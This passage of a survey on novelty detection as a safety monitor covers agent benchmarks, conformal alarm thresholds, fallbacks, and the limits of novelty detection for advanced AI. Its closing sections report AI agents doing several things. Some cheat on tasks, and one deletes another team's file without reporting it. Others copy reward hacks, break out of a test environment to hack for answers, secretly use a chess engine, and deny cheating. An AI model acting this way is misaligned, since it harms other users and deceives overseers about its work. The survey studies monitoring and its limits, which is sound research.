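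That version had the highest overall success rate, 66.6%. The version with both the learner and the behavior network had the best detection rate, 88.7%, but the lowest success rate, 61.9%. It succeeded less often than the basic version on eight of the ten types, though some of the gap may be due to chance.

Goel and colleagues blame a feedback loop in which exploration can trigger alarms and alarms can trigger more exploration. The detection scores don't capture this problem because they count only false alarms raised before the novelty appears. A needless alarm after that point can still send the agent to investigate while its rival collects the materials.

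### Changes that defeat the original strategy

A test of adaptation needs changes that make the old strategy fail. *NovPhy* ensures this by giving each changed task a different solution from its normal counterpart. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, automated the idea for language-model agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. Their method, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), works as follows:

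1. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, attempts a task eight times. The method keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. A model reads the attempts and lists what the strategies took for granted, for example that a certain folder is writable.
3. It proposes changes that make one of these assumptions false, such as making the folder read-only. The instructions and the test for success stay the same.
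4. The method keeps a change only if the original reference solution now fails, an adapted solution works, and GPT-5.5 succeeds at least once in eight new attempts. The successful attempts must show real adaptation, and no attempt may cheat.

One task is to count the lines containing words such as "ERROR" in a set of log files. The change stores the same text in a different encoding, so an ordinary search finds nothing and gives no error message. In one run, GPT-5.5 noticed that the zero counts looked suspicious but repeated the search and reported them anyway. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, inspected the raw bytes, identified the encoding and got the right counts.

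Singh and colleagues tested seven models on three sets of tasks, with five attempts per task. The table gives average success rates.

| Test set | Task pairs | Original | Changed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ET-eval | 140 | 84.1% | 53.4% | 30.7 |
| TB-Lite | 118 | 63.6% | 37.6% | 26.0 |
| TB-2 | 87 | 56.2% | 39.8% | 16.5 |

Skill at the original tasks did not reliably predict adaptation. On ET-eval, GPT-5.4-mini fell from 94.5% to 61.9%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell only from 89.4% to 74.2%. These drops do not measure how often ordinary software changes would make an agent fail, because the method discards changes that leave the original solution working.

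Singh and colleagues then added a description of the change to the instructions, without advice on how to respond. They measured how much of the loss this recovered:

$$\frac{\text{success when told} - \text{success when not told}}{\text{success on original task} - \text{success when not told}}$$

On ET-eval, the average was 71.7%, and it ranged from 59.2% to 82.1% across models. Information about a change can therefore be very useful. But these agents learned exactly what had changed before they began, while a novelty detector would have indicated only that something was different.

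### From recognition to revision

To find out where agents got stuck, Singh and colleagues had a model based on GPT-5.5 label every step of the ET-eval runs. The table compares GPT-5.5 with Grok-4.20, a model from xAI.

| Share of runs on changed tasks | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized that something was unexpected | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed the cause | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the strategy and got past the obstacle | 77.5% | 47.1% |
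| Completed the task | 74.5% | 35.5% |

The two models were equally good at recognizing a problem, so better detection alone would not have closed the gap. Grok-4.20 retried a failed approach at least once in 41% of its runs, compared with 10% for GPT-5.5. The comparison favors GPT-5.5 because it ran with high reasoning effort while Grok-4.20 ran in a non-reasoning mode, and because every changed task was one that GPT-5.5 had solved.

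Diagnosis was also associated with task completion within each model. When Grok-4.20 got past the obstacle, it completed the task 64% of the time if it had diagnosed the obstacle first and 20% of the time if it hadn't. The figures for GPT-5.5 were 96% and 68%, and the other five models showed the same pattern. Some of this may arise because some changes are easier both to diagnose and to handle.

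This doesn't necessarily conflict with the SAIL-ON finding that characterization added little, because the two kinds of characterization differ. In SAIL-ON's final phase, agents had to describe novelties in terms of the program's hierarchy. Knowing that a novelty concerns "objects" or "relations" doesn't help an agent decide what to do, whereas a diagnosis such as "the logs are in a different encoding" nearly gives it the solution.

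In *AdaExploreBench*, Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026) found a similar link between understanding a change and performing well. Their agents choose among four actions in cases from fields such as finance and healthcare, and a hidden rule determines which action is best. Partway through, the rule changes without warning, so that a different factor starts to matter and another factor's effect reverses. Agents can test made-up cases at any time to learn the rule. The table shows the four best of eight models. Accuracy is scaled so that random choices score 0 and perfect choices score 100, and the recognition score measures how well the agent identified what had changed.

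| Model | Accuracy | Recognition of the change | Different cases tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 67 | 64 | 88 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 62 | 48 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 53 | 45 | 113 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 26 | 42 |

The ranking by accuracy matches the ranking by recognition. Over all eight models, though, accuracy was almost as strongly correlated with the number of cases tested (0.92) as with recognition (0.93), so general ability may explain much of both correlations. Testing more cases does not seem to be what improved accuracy. When Wang and colleagues forced agents to test more, the average rose from 34 to 54 cases, but accuracy did not improve.

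Agents that respond well to a change may have to explore more to do so. GPT-6 Sol was about as accurate with the rule change as without it (61.9 against 62.5), but it tested 99 cases with the change and 57 without it.

### Training agents to adapt

Singh and colleagues also tried to use reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to adapt. The table gives its success rates on ET-eval, whose tasks were not in the training data. For the last three rows, half of the training tasks were changed versions of the other half.

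| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| Ordinary tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| Ordinary and changed tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% |
| The same, with the model labeling the purpose of each action | 64.3% | 37.9% |
| The same, with rewards for trying new fixes after a diagnosis | 53.9% | 25.1% |

Ordinary training made the model better at the tasks but widened the gap between its performance on the original and changed versions. Including changed tasks in training nearly tripled its success on new changed tasks without lowering its success on the original ones. On the harder TB-Lite tasks, success on changed versions rose only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

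The labels were "execute", "inspect", "diagnose", "revise" and "verify". Making the model choose one before each command helped, but the rewards in the last row backfired. They depended on the labels and on whether commands succeeded, not on whether a diagnosis was correct, so the model learned to produce the label more often than an actual diagnosis. It followed 88% of failures with an action labeled as diagnosis or revision, up from 32%, while the share of its commands that failed rose from 17% to 41%.

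These training methods improved the model by teaching it what to do when a command gave an unexpected result. None of them added a separate novelty detector.

### When an alarm is worth its cost

The findings from SAIL-ON and language-model agents are compatible because they involve different kinds of change. Many SAIL-ON novelties left the old strategy working, so an agent could do well without noticing them. AGNI includes only changes that make the original solution fail, and the rule changes in AdaExploreBench alter which action is best in a substantial share of cases. An agent facing such changes has to respond to evidence of them, even if it never reports a novelty.

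A separate alarm is redundant if the agent's strategy does not depend on what changed, or if the agent keeps updating the relevant facts anyway. It may also add little if the failure is obvious, as when a command returns an error. An alarm is most useful when the old strategy no longer works, nothing makes the failure obvious, and the agent won't reconsider unless prompted. The log files with the new encoding meet the first two of these conditions.

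A novelty alarm has to lead to a good revision often enough to make up for the games lost to the exploration it triggers. Suppose that an agent loses the equivalent of three games investigating an alarm, and that a successful repair wins it ten extra games over the rest of the trial. If half of all novelties are harmful and the agent can repair a third of those, the average gain is 10 × 1/2 × 1/3, or about 1.7 games, which is less than the three it loses. If every novelty is harmful and the agent can repair two thirds of them, the average gain is about 6.7 games. A better repair method can therefore make the same detector worth using.

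### Success that should still cause concern

A task score does not show why an agent succeeded. The basic Polycraft agent coped with the rival that mined diamonds first only by luck, and with a different plan it could have failed without warning. When an agent succeeds this way, its operators also get no sign that it is working under untested conditions. For safety purposes, a missed novelty is therefore a monitoring failure even if it does not lower the score.

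Successful adaptation can also be a concern, because the score may not reflect how the agent achieved it. In Polycraft, breaking every birch tree counted as a success, but nobody there had a use for the trees. Singh and colleagues caution that their evaluation does not establish that an agent's behavior is safe. In one of their examples, an agent had to repair a program that installs software packages, which a hidden setting had stopped from searching the online package index. The successful agent found the setting and deleted it. That was reasonable for a repair task, but on a company's computers an administrator might have added the same setting to keep out unapproved software, and an agent that deleted it would still pass the test.

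## From an alarm to a safe action

An agent that adapts to a change may adapt in a way nobody intended. When novelty detection serves as a safeguard, the system usually responds to an alarm more cautiously, by no longer relying on the model's output. It can decline to answer, hand over to a person, slow down to gain time, or switch to a simpler controller whose behavior is easier to predict. For example, *Deep Learning-Based Meat Freshness Detection with Segmentation and OOD-Aware Classification* (2026) describes an image classifier with a "No Result" option, which leaves unusual or poor-quality photographs for a person to judge.

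All of these responses have drawbacks. A person has to look at the photograph, a slower vehicle arrives later, and a simpler controller usually performs worse in normal conditions.

### When to act on an alarm

In 1970, Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to answer if declining has a fixed cost, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) recounts. Similar reasoning applies to alarms. Let $P$ be the probability that an alarm is real, $B$ the harm that a response prevents if it is, and $C$ the cost of a needless response. Responding is worthwhile on average if

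$$P\,B > (1 - P)\,C$$

If one alarm in five is real, there are four needless responses for every useful one, so $B$ must be more than four times $C$.

When novel inputs are rare, $P$ can be very low. Suppose one input in 1,000 is novel, and a detector catches 40% of novel inputs but also flags 5% of familiar ones. For every 1,000 inputs, it raises on average about 50 false alarms and 0.4 real ones, so under 1% of its alarms are real. Responding to each alarm is then worthwhile only if a response to a real one prevents at least about 125 times as much harm as a needless response causes. That could be true if the response is a glance at a photograph and a miss could injure someone. It is much less likely for emergency braking on a busy road, where a needless stop could cause a collision.

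The table shows how the result changes with the rate of novelty and the quality of the detector.

| Novel inputs | Familiar inputs flagged | Novel inputs caught | False alarms per 1,000 inputs | Real alarms per 1,000 inputs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 40% | 50 | 0.4 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 100% | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 40% | 5 | 0.4 | 7% |
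| 1 in 1,000 | 0.04% | 40% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 40% | 50 | 4 | 7% |
| 1 in 9 | 5% | 40% | 44 | 44 | 50% |

Catching every novel input would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 2%. Reducing false alarms helps much more, but for half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only one familiar input in 2,500. The usual benchmark threshold, which accepts 95% of familiar inputs, causes far too many false alarms when novelties are this rare.

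*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) warns that too many false alarms can cause alert fatigue and erode trust in the system, which makes people more likely to ignore real alarms.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

An unfamiliar input does not always need a response. A classifier trained on photographs may correctly label a drawing of a dog but mislabel an ordinary photograph of a husky. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) therefore argues that developers should judge a safety monitor by how well it discards wrong predictions. It warns that very good OOD detection results can give a false impression of safety. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to software that finds the runway during a landing. It separates monitors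 that check the operating conditions from those that look for inputs unlike the training data and those that try to predict the model's errors.

Methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs often predict errors poorly. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) tested ImageNet classifiers on corrupted photographs, artistic renditions, and photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. All the images showed known classes, so a correct answer was always available. In the table, AUROC is the chance that a wrong prediction gets a higher novelty score than a correct one.

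| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Energy | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.675 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |

The softmax score was best on all three networks, which fits the earlier results of Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier on images and Liu and colleagues on video. On ViT-B/16, Mahalanobis distance was worse than guessing. Liu and colleagues also report that outlier exposure does not help predict errors, because it compresses the model's confidence on familiar inputs, which makes right and wrong answers harder to tell apart.

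Distances can still add a little information to the softmax score. Shin and Kim combined the score with a distance to training examples of the predicted class, using only the directions in feature space along which features vary least. The combination matched or beat softmax in 382 of 385 tests on their main measure, but it raised the average AUROC by only 0.001 on ViT-B/16 and 0.009 on EfficientNet-B4. It also cannot catch an input that looks typical of the wrong class.

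A system that may meet new classes has to consider both problems, because a classifier can be confident about an airplane that it calls a cat. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best rule for this case. As before, let $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ be the densities of familiar and OOD inputs, and $\pi$ the share of inputs that are OOD. Let $r(x)$ be the expected cost of the model's errors on $x$ if it is familiar. The system should decline to answer if

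$$r(x) + (c_2 - c_3)\,\frac{\pi}{1 - \pi}\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} > c_1$$

where $c_1$ is the cost of declining a familiar input, $c_2$ the cost of answering an OOD one, and $c_3$ the cost of declining an OOD one.

Suppose the system declines by asking a person, which always has a loss of 1. A wrong label on a familiar input has a loss of 10, answering an OOD input has a loss of 101, and one input in 1,000 is OOD. The system should then ask when, roughly, $r(x) + 0.1\,q(x)/p(x) > 1$. If the model has a 5% chance of error, $r(x)$ is 0.5, and the system should ask when the OOD density is more than five times the familiar density. If the chance of error is above 10%, it should ask however familiar the input is.

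Franc and colleagues tested this on synthetic data, requiring each system to accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of OOD ones. Combining the two scores gave an error rate of 13.3% on the accepted familiar inputs. Of three single-score methods, two had error rates of 14.3% and 15.7%, and the third could not meet the requirements. Developers rarely know $q(x)$ or $\pi$, so they have to substitute a novelty score and choose its weight themselves.

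### What a conformal threshold guarantees

Even without any OOD examples, a developer can control how often a detector flags familiar inputs. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe how to do this with conformal prediction, a method that compares a new score with scores from held-out data:

1. Set aside $n$ familiar inputs that the detector did not train on, and compute their novelty scores.
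2. For a new input, count how many of these scores are at least as high as its own.
3. Add 1 to the count and divide by $n + 1$ to get the input's p-value.
4. Flag the input if its p-value is no greater than the chosen false-alarm rate.

With 99 held-out inputs and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector flags a new input if at most four of the held-out scores are as high as its own. If the new input is familiar, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of being in the top five, however good or bad the detector is.

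For the same reason, the threshold doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch novel inputs. The argument would hold even if the novelty score were a random number, and the detector would then catch only 5% of them. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) similarly note in *Beyond Validity* that a rule that never flags anything meets every limit on the share of flags that are false.

They also show that such a limit can make a perfect detector miss rare novelties. In their example, a standard procedure tests 1,000 inputs against 1,000 held-out scores and limits the expected share of false flags to 10%. It flags $k$ inputs only if their p-values are all at most $0.1k/1{,}000$. No p-value can be below 1/1,001, so the procedure can't flag anything without at least ten very low ones. It finds all the anomalies if there are ten and they score higher than every familiar input, but if there are only five,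 it finds an average of 3% of them.

Bates and colleagues stress that the guarantee on false alarms holds only on average over possible sets of held-out data. With 99 held-out inputs and a target of 5%, roughly one developer in ten would get a threshold whose real false-alarm rate is above 8%. The guarantee also requires new inputs of familiar kinds to come from the same conditions as the held-out ones. False alarms accumulate over time even if the rate per input is correct.

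Developers can limit how often a detector misses a danger they have examples of. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) uses conformal methods to control how often a camera-based alarm misses a fire. Developers can also measure the effect of some simple checks. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives the example of a vehicle component intended only for Germany. If half of its use outside the intended conditions happens abroad, and a check catches 99% of that half, the check alone catches 49.5% of all use outside those conditions. For more general detectors, however, the paper concludes that developers can measure the false-alarm rate but cannot give an absolute detection rate.

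### A robot that reads gauges

In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for a robot that inspects gauges, a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot with a camera that can turn and zoom. Failures known in advance, such as a partly hidden gauge or a wide viewing angle, are dangerous because the robot may report a wrong reading. The OOD conditions were glare, shadows and blur, which prevent the robot from getting any reading.

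The monitor uses two world models that predict the next video frame. One was trained on 14 videos of successful inspections and the other on 14 videos of known failures. Each model's score for a new video is its largest prediction error, measured on a compressed version of the frames. Ho and colleagues set the thresholds with another 45 successes and 37 failures. If only the success model predicts the video well, the monitor reports a success, and if only the failure model does, it reports a known failure. If both predict badly, it reports an OOD case.

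They tested the monitor on 45 successes, 37 known failures and 53 OOD videos, each about ten seconds long. The table shows the share of each kind that the monitor identified correctly.

| Calibration videos within the threshold | OOD | Known failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91% | 92% | 91% |
| 95% | 77% | 89% | 76% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 9% |

With the loosest threshold, the monitor missed every OOD video. It also stopped recognizing most successes, because it identifies a success partly by the failure model's large error, and fewer errors count as large when the threshold is loose.

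The 91% figure for OOD videos comes from 48 of 53 videos, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 96%. The figure may also be too high, because Ho and colleagues preferred the 90% threshold after comparing test results. They do not claim that the conformal guarantee holds, because conditions in use may differ from those in the calibration videos.

The robot's response depends on the diagnosis. After a known failure, it records the gauge and returns to it at the end of its round. If the image is blurry because the gauge is far away, it zooms in and checks again. On recorded video, the monitor typically reached its decision two to four seconds before a human observer. On the robot, each decision took about three minutes, mostly because the data had to travel over a network to models on external computers.

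### Early warning of sepsis

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a model that uses hospital records to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model compares each case with stored examples of septic and non-septic patients. If the case resembles neither group closely enough, COMPOSER labels it "indeterminate" instead of giving a risk score. In data on more than 515,000 patients, this happened for about 20% of predictions for non-septic patients and 8% for septic ones.

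COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour in intensive care at a hospital whose data it had not trained on, compared with 0.296 for an ordinary neural network. In a 20-bed unit, that is about one false alarm every 70 minutes instead of one every 10 minutes. The "indeterminate" label may not account for the whole difference, because COMPOSER also handles missing data differently.

Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied the model's use in two emergency departments in San Diego. Nurses received 235 alerts a month in total, fewer than two per nurse. Over five months, 9.5% of sepsis patients died in the hospital, compared with the 11.4% expected from earlier data. The decrease was significant at only one of the two sites. The study was not randomized, and it did not test how much the "indeterminate"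 label contributed.

Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues later found that only about a quarter of COMPOSER's alarms were real, although 17% to 18% of the patients had sepsis (*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, 2025). They added a second check for borderline risk scores, in which a language model searches the clinical notes for signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it. This raised the share of real alarms to 53% on past records and 58% in live use, and the system still caught almost the same share of sepsis cases. A second check could reduce false novelty alarms in the same way, though the alarms in this study were for sepsis.

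The 2021 paper acknowledges that it is unclear how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low-risk one. If neither produces an alert, a nurse could mistake an indeterminate case for a low-risk one. The paper suggests dividing indeterminate cases into categories, each with its own recommendation, such as ordering more laboratory tests.

### What makes a fallback safe

If the sepsis model gives no answer, doctors and nurses can still look for sepsis as they would without it. An image classifier can also safely withhold an answer if someone will look at the photograph later. The gauge robot can safely wait if the equipment it is inspecting does not need urgent attention.

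A moving vehicle has no equivalent of declining to answer. At 30 meters per second, a car travels 150 meters in the five seconds its driver takes to look up and take control. A drone that switches off its motors falls. An aircraft can abandon a landing only while it has enough height and speed to climb away. A software agent that stops halfway through moving records may leave some of them missing from both the source and the destination.

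A safe fallback must be reachable from whatever state the system is in when the alarm comes, and in the time available. This often requires planning before the action starts. For example, a car can keep its speed low enough to stop within the distance it can see, and a software agent can check copied records before deleting the originals.

The fallback also has to work in the conditions that caused the alarm. If glare has blinded the camera, a simpler controller that relies on the same camera is no safer, although one that uses radar might be. Hard braking may be safe on a dry road but not on ice. Handing control to a person works only if they are paying attention and understand the situation, which is unlikely after a long run of false alarms.

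Finishing an action is sometimes safer than stopping. A car that receives an alarm while crossing a railway line should clear the tracks before it pulls over.

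## Novelty detection as a safeguard for advanced AI

Developers can list most of the ways a gauge-reading robot might fail, but they can't do this for a general-purpose system, such as a language-model agent that writes software and operates computers. One proposed safeguard is to let such a system act freely in situations like those in its training and make it stop or ask for help in any others.

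### The argument and its premises

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, gave an influential early version of this idea. They wanted a system in a new environment to perform well most of the time and to detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. One of their examples is a cleaning robot that learned its job in factories. In an office, it might use chemicals too harsh for the surroundings or try to wash a pet with soap.

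As a case for relying on novelty detection, the argument has four premises:

1. Serious misbehavior happens mainly on inputs unlike the training data.
2. A detector can flag these inputs before the system acts on them.
3. Alarms are rare enough for people to take them seriously.
4. The system has a safe fallback when an alarm comes.

Novelty detection prevents harm only when the misbehavior happens on an unfamiliar input, the detector flags it in time, and the response works, so a weakness in any of these limits the whole safeguard. Suppose half of all serious misbehavior happens on unfamiliar inputs, the detector flags 80% of those cases in time, and the response prevents harm in 90% of the flagged cases. The safeguard then prevents harm in 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 36% of all cases of serious misbehavior. Even with a perfect detector and response, it would prevent harm in only half of them, because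 the other half happen on familiar inputs.

### A proof that asking for help can work

The strongest formal defense of the idea is *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025). Most learning algorithms with performance guarantees essentially try every possible behavior, which is acceptable only if the agent can recover from every mistake. Suppose an agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without outside information, it can't tell which is which, and it gets only one attempt.

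Plaut and colleagues study an agent that can ask a mentor, at each step, what the mentor would do in the current state. The agent asks when the state is unlike those it has experience of, and otherwise mostly acts on its own. Its regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus its own, from the same starting point. Plaut and colleagues prove that, over $T$ steps, both the regret and the number of questions can grow more slowly than $T$, so the average regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks both approach zero. This holds even if some mistakes are irreversible and the agent never sees the same state twice.

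The proof shows that requests for help become rare, but it assumes a safe fallback in the form of a competent mentor who is always available. It also assumes a trustworthy measure of similarity between states, so that what the agent learned in one state applies to others nearby. If two states count as similar but require different actions, the guarantee no longer holds.

The guarantee can also take a very long time to become useful. After $T$ steps in an $n$-dimensional state space, the bound on average regret shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. Halving it takes 16 times as many steps when $n = 1$, but about 4 million times as many when $n = 10$. This is a worst-case bound, so an agent may learn much faster in practice.

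### Misbehavior on ordinary tasks

The premise that serious misbehavior happens mainly on unfamiliar inputs fits accidents like the cleaning robot's, but it is a poor fit for reward hacking, in which a system cheats to get credit for a task it has not properly done.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports how often agents cheat on what the company calls ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and averages results over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. Gray Swan keeps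 its scenarios private, so the exact tasks are new to the models, but requests to free up disk space are routine.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. The effect carried over to new problems with no teammates' work to copy, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. Messages from teammates are routine inputs for such agents, so a novelty detector would be unlikely to flag them.

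However, the premise concerns serious misbehavior, and much of this cheating does little harm. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports from users whose agents misbehaved. An automatic classifier rated 79% of the reports negligible or minor and 3.4% severe, meaning the harm was critical or irreversible. The reports are unverified and don't show how often agents work without incident.

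InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. It also mentions research by Anthropic in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. If training teaches misbehavior, that misbehavior is likely to appear on inputs that resemble the training data.

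Some apparent cheating may come from unclear instructions. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Minh Hoang (2026) asked OpenAI's Astra to play chess against a strong program as a test of its "ability". Astra secretly used a chess engine in all 20 attempts. After Minh Hoang added a definition saying that the test measured the model's own reasoning, Astra did not use the engine in any of five attempts. The second sample is small, but the result suggests that better instructions can prevent some misbehavior. A novelty score would probably not have helped, because the two prompts were almost identical.

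Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked. Models may also be able to tell tests from real use, so good behavior on familiar test inputs may not carry over to real use.

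### A familiar coin in a new place

An agent can also misbehave when familiar things are arranged in a new way. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agent learned to reach it reliably.

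Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward, so nothing in the training data determined which goal the agent would learn. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, which suggests that its goal was to go right rather than to reach the wall.

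Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. To distinguish this from incompetence, they test whether the agent's path is better explained by pursuit of some goal or by a policy with no goal. An agent shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward but the goal explanation fits better. In a small grid world, an agent that went to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of pursuing a goal under this test, compared with 0.07 for an agent that got stuck when its starting point moved. They consider goal misgeneralization potentially more dangerous than incompetence because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more damage.

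The score alone can hide the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, an agent with the standard training collected the moved coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The trained agent was not looking for the coin and often ran into it on the way.

The CoinRun agent fails only when the coin moves, which is consistent with the premise that misbehavior happens on unfamiliar inputs, although the coin, the wall and the enemies are all familiar and only their arrangement is new. The example also shows how a similarity measure can undermine Plaut and colleagues' guarantee, because two levels that differ only in the coin's position are almost identical pixel by pixel but can require different actions.

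### An agent that asks for help too late

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a CoinRun agent could detect a change in the coin's location and ask for help. They trained one agent with the coin at the far right and a second, the expert, with the coin in random places. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the expert chose its next action.

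Trinh and colleagues first made the agent ask for help when it was unsure how to act, using measures such as its largest action probability, its largest logit and the entropy of its choices. Across 1,000 levels, asking for help always beat acting without it. But the agent rarely asked when it encountered the coin, and mostly asked at the far wall, after it had passed the coin.

Trinh and colleagues then tried an anomaly detector, applied either to the game's images or to the agent's own features. It worked better than the uncertainty measures, especially when applied to the features. However, an agent that asked for help at random, but just as often overall, clearly outperformed the uncertainty measures and did about as well as the anomaly detectors. The researchers suspect that random requests helped because many came early in the level, before the agent could make a mistake.

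The researchers also trained help-seeking policies directly on the changed levels, which a real developer could not do, to find out what a better method could achieve. A policy that used the images asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. One that used the agent's features asked 6.1% of the time with the coin and 13.4% without it. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the expert's guidance was often useful.

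This suggests that the agent's features did not represent the coin at all. Langosco and colleagues had also found that the part of their agent that estimates future reward gave about the same value whether or not a coin was visible. Like Li and colleagues' image classifiers, the agent did not need to learn the missing feature, because it could earn every reward by going right. A model with much broader training would probably represent the coin, but it is harder to define what counts as unfamiliar to such a model.

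### What is unfamiliar to a language model?

*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes that training language models on broad web data has blurred the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Even so, the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes these models as fundamentally bounded by their training data. But that data covers a large part of the internet, and few developers could say whether a given request resembles anything in it.

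One solution is to compare inputs with a narrower reference set. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a cooking recipe sent to a model trained to summarize news articles. A detector can flag the recipe because it isn't news, even if the underlying language model has seen many recipes. "Out-of-distribution" then means outside the intended use rather than different from everything in training.

Long agent runs are hard to screen for novelty because nearly every run is new as a whole, even when all its parts are familiar. An agent with 20 familiar kinds of action that takes 30 actions in a run could produce about $10^{39}$ different sequences. A detector that flags any new sequence would raise an alarm on almost every run, and people would soon ignore it. Checking each action separately would raise few alarms but could miss a dangerous combination. For example, an office agent might routinely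 read customer records and send emails, but it should not email the records to a stranger. To catch this, the detector has to compare runs by the combinations that matter, which requires somebody to know what those combinations are.

The most extensive recent test on language models is Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*. They treat safe prompts as the familiar data and harmful ones as OOD, so the detector needs no harmful examples for training. It works as follows:

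1. Collect about 40,000 safe prompts from public sets of instructions and conversations.
2. Use three text-encoding models to turn each prompt into three lists of numbers.
3. For each encoding, compute four measures of how a prompt relates to its nearest neighbors, such as whether it falls within the region that the safe prompts cover.
4. Fit a model to the resulting 12 measurements for safe prompts, and flag new prompts that don't fit it.

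The table gives results for the version that uses a one-class SVM in the last step. The final column reports FPR@95 as the rate of false alarms, not misses.

| Source of harmful text | AUROC | Safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful text |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.99 | 2% |
| Civil Comments | 0.97 | 17% |
| AdvBench | 0.96 | 17% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.86 | 45% |
| HarmBench | 0.81 | 59% |
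| MaliciousInstruct | 0.76 | 68% |
| XSTest | 0.58 | 88% |

Older OOD methods did far worse. OpenMax, for example, had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.80 on the six tests of toxic and hateful language, including OffensEval and Civil Comments.

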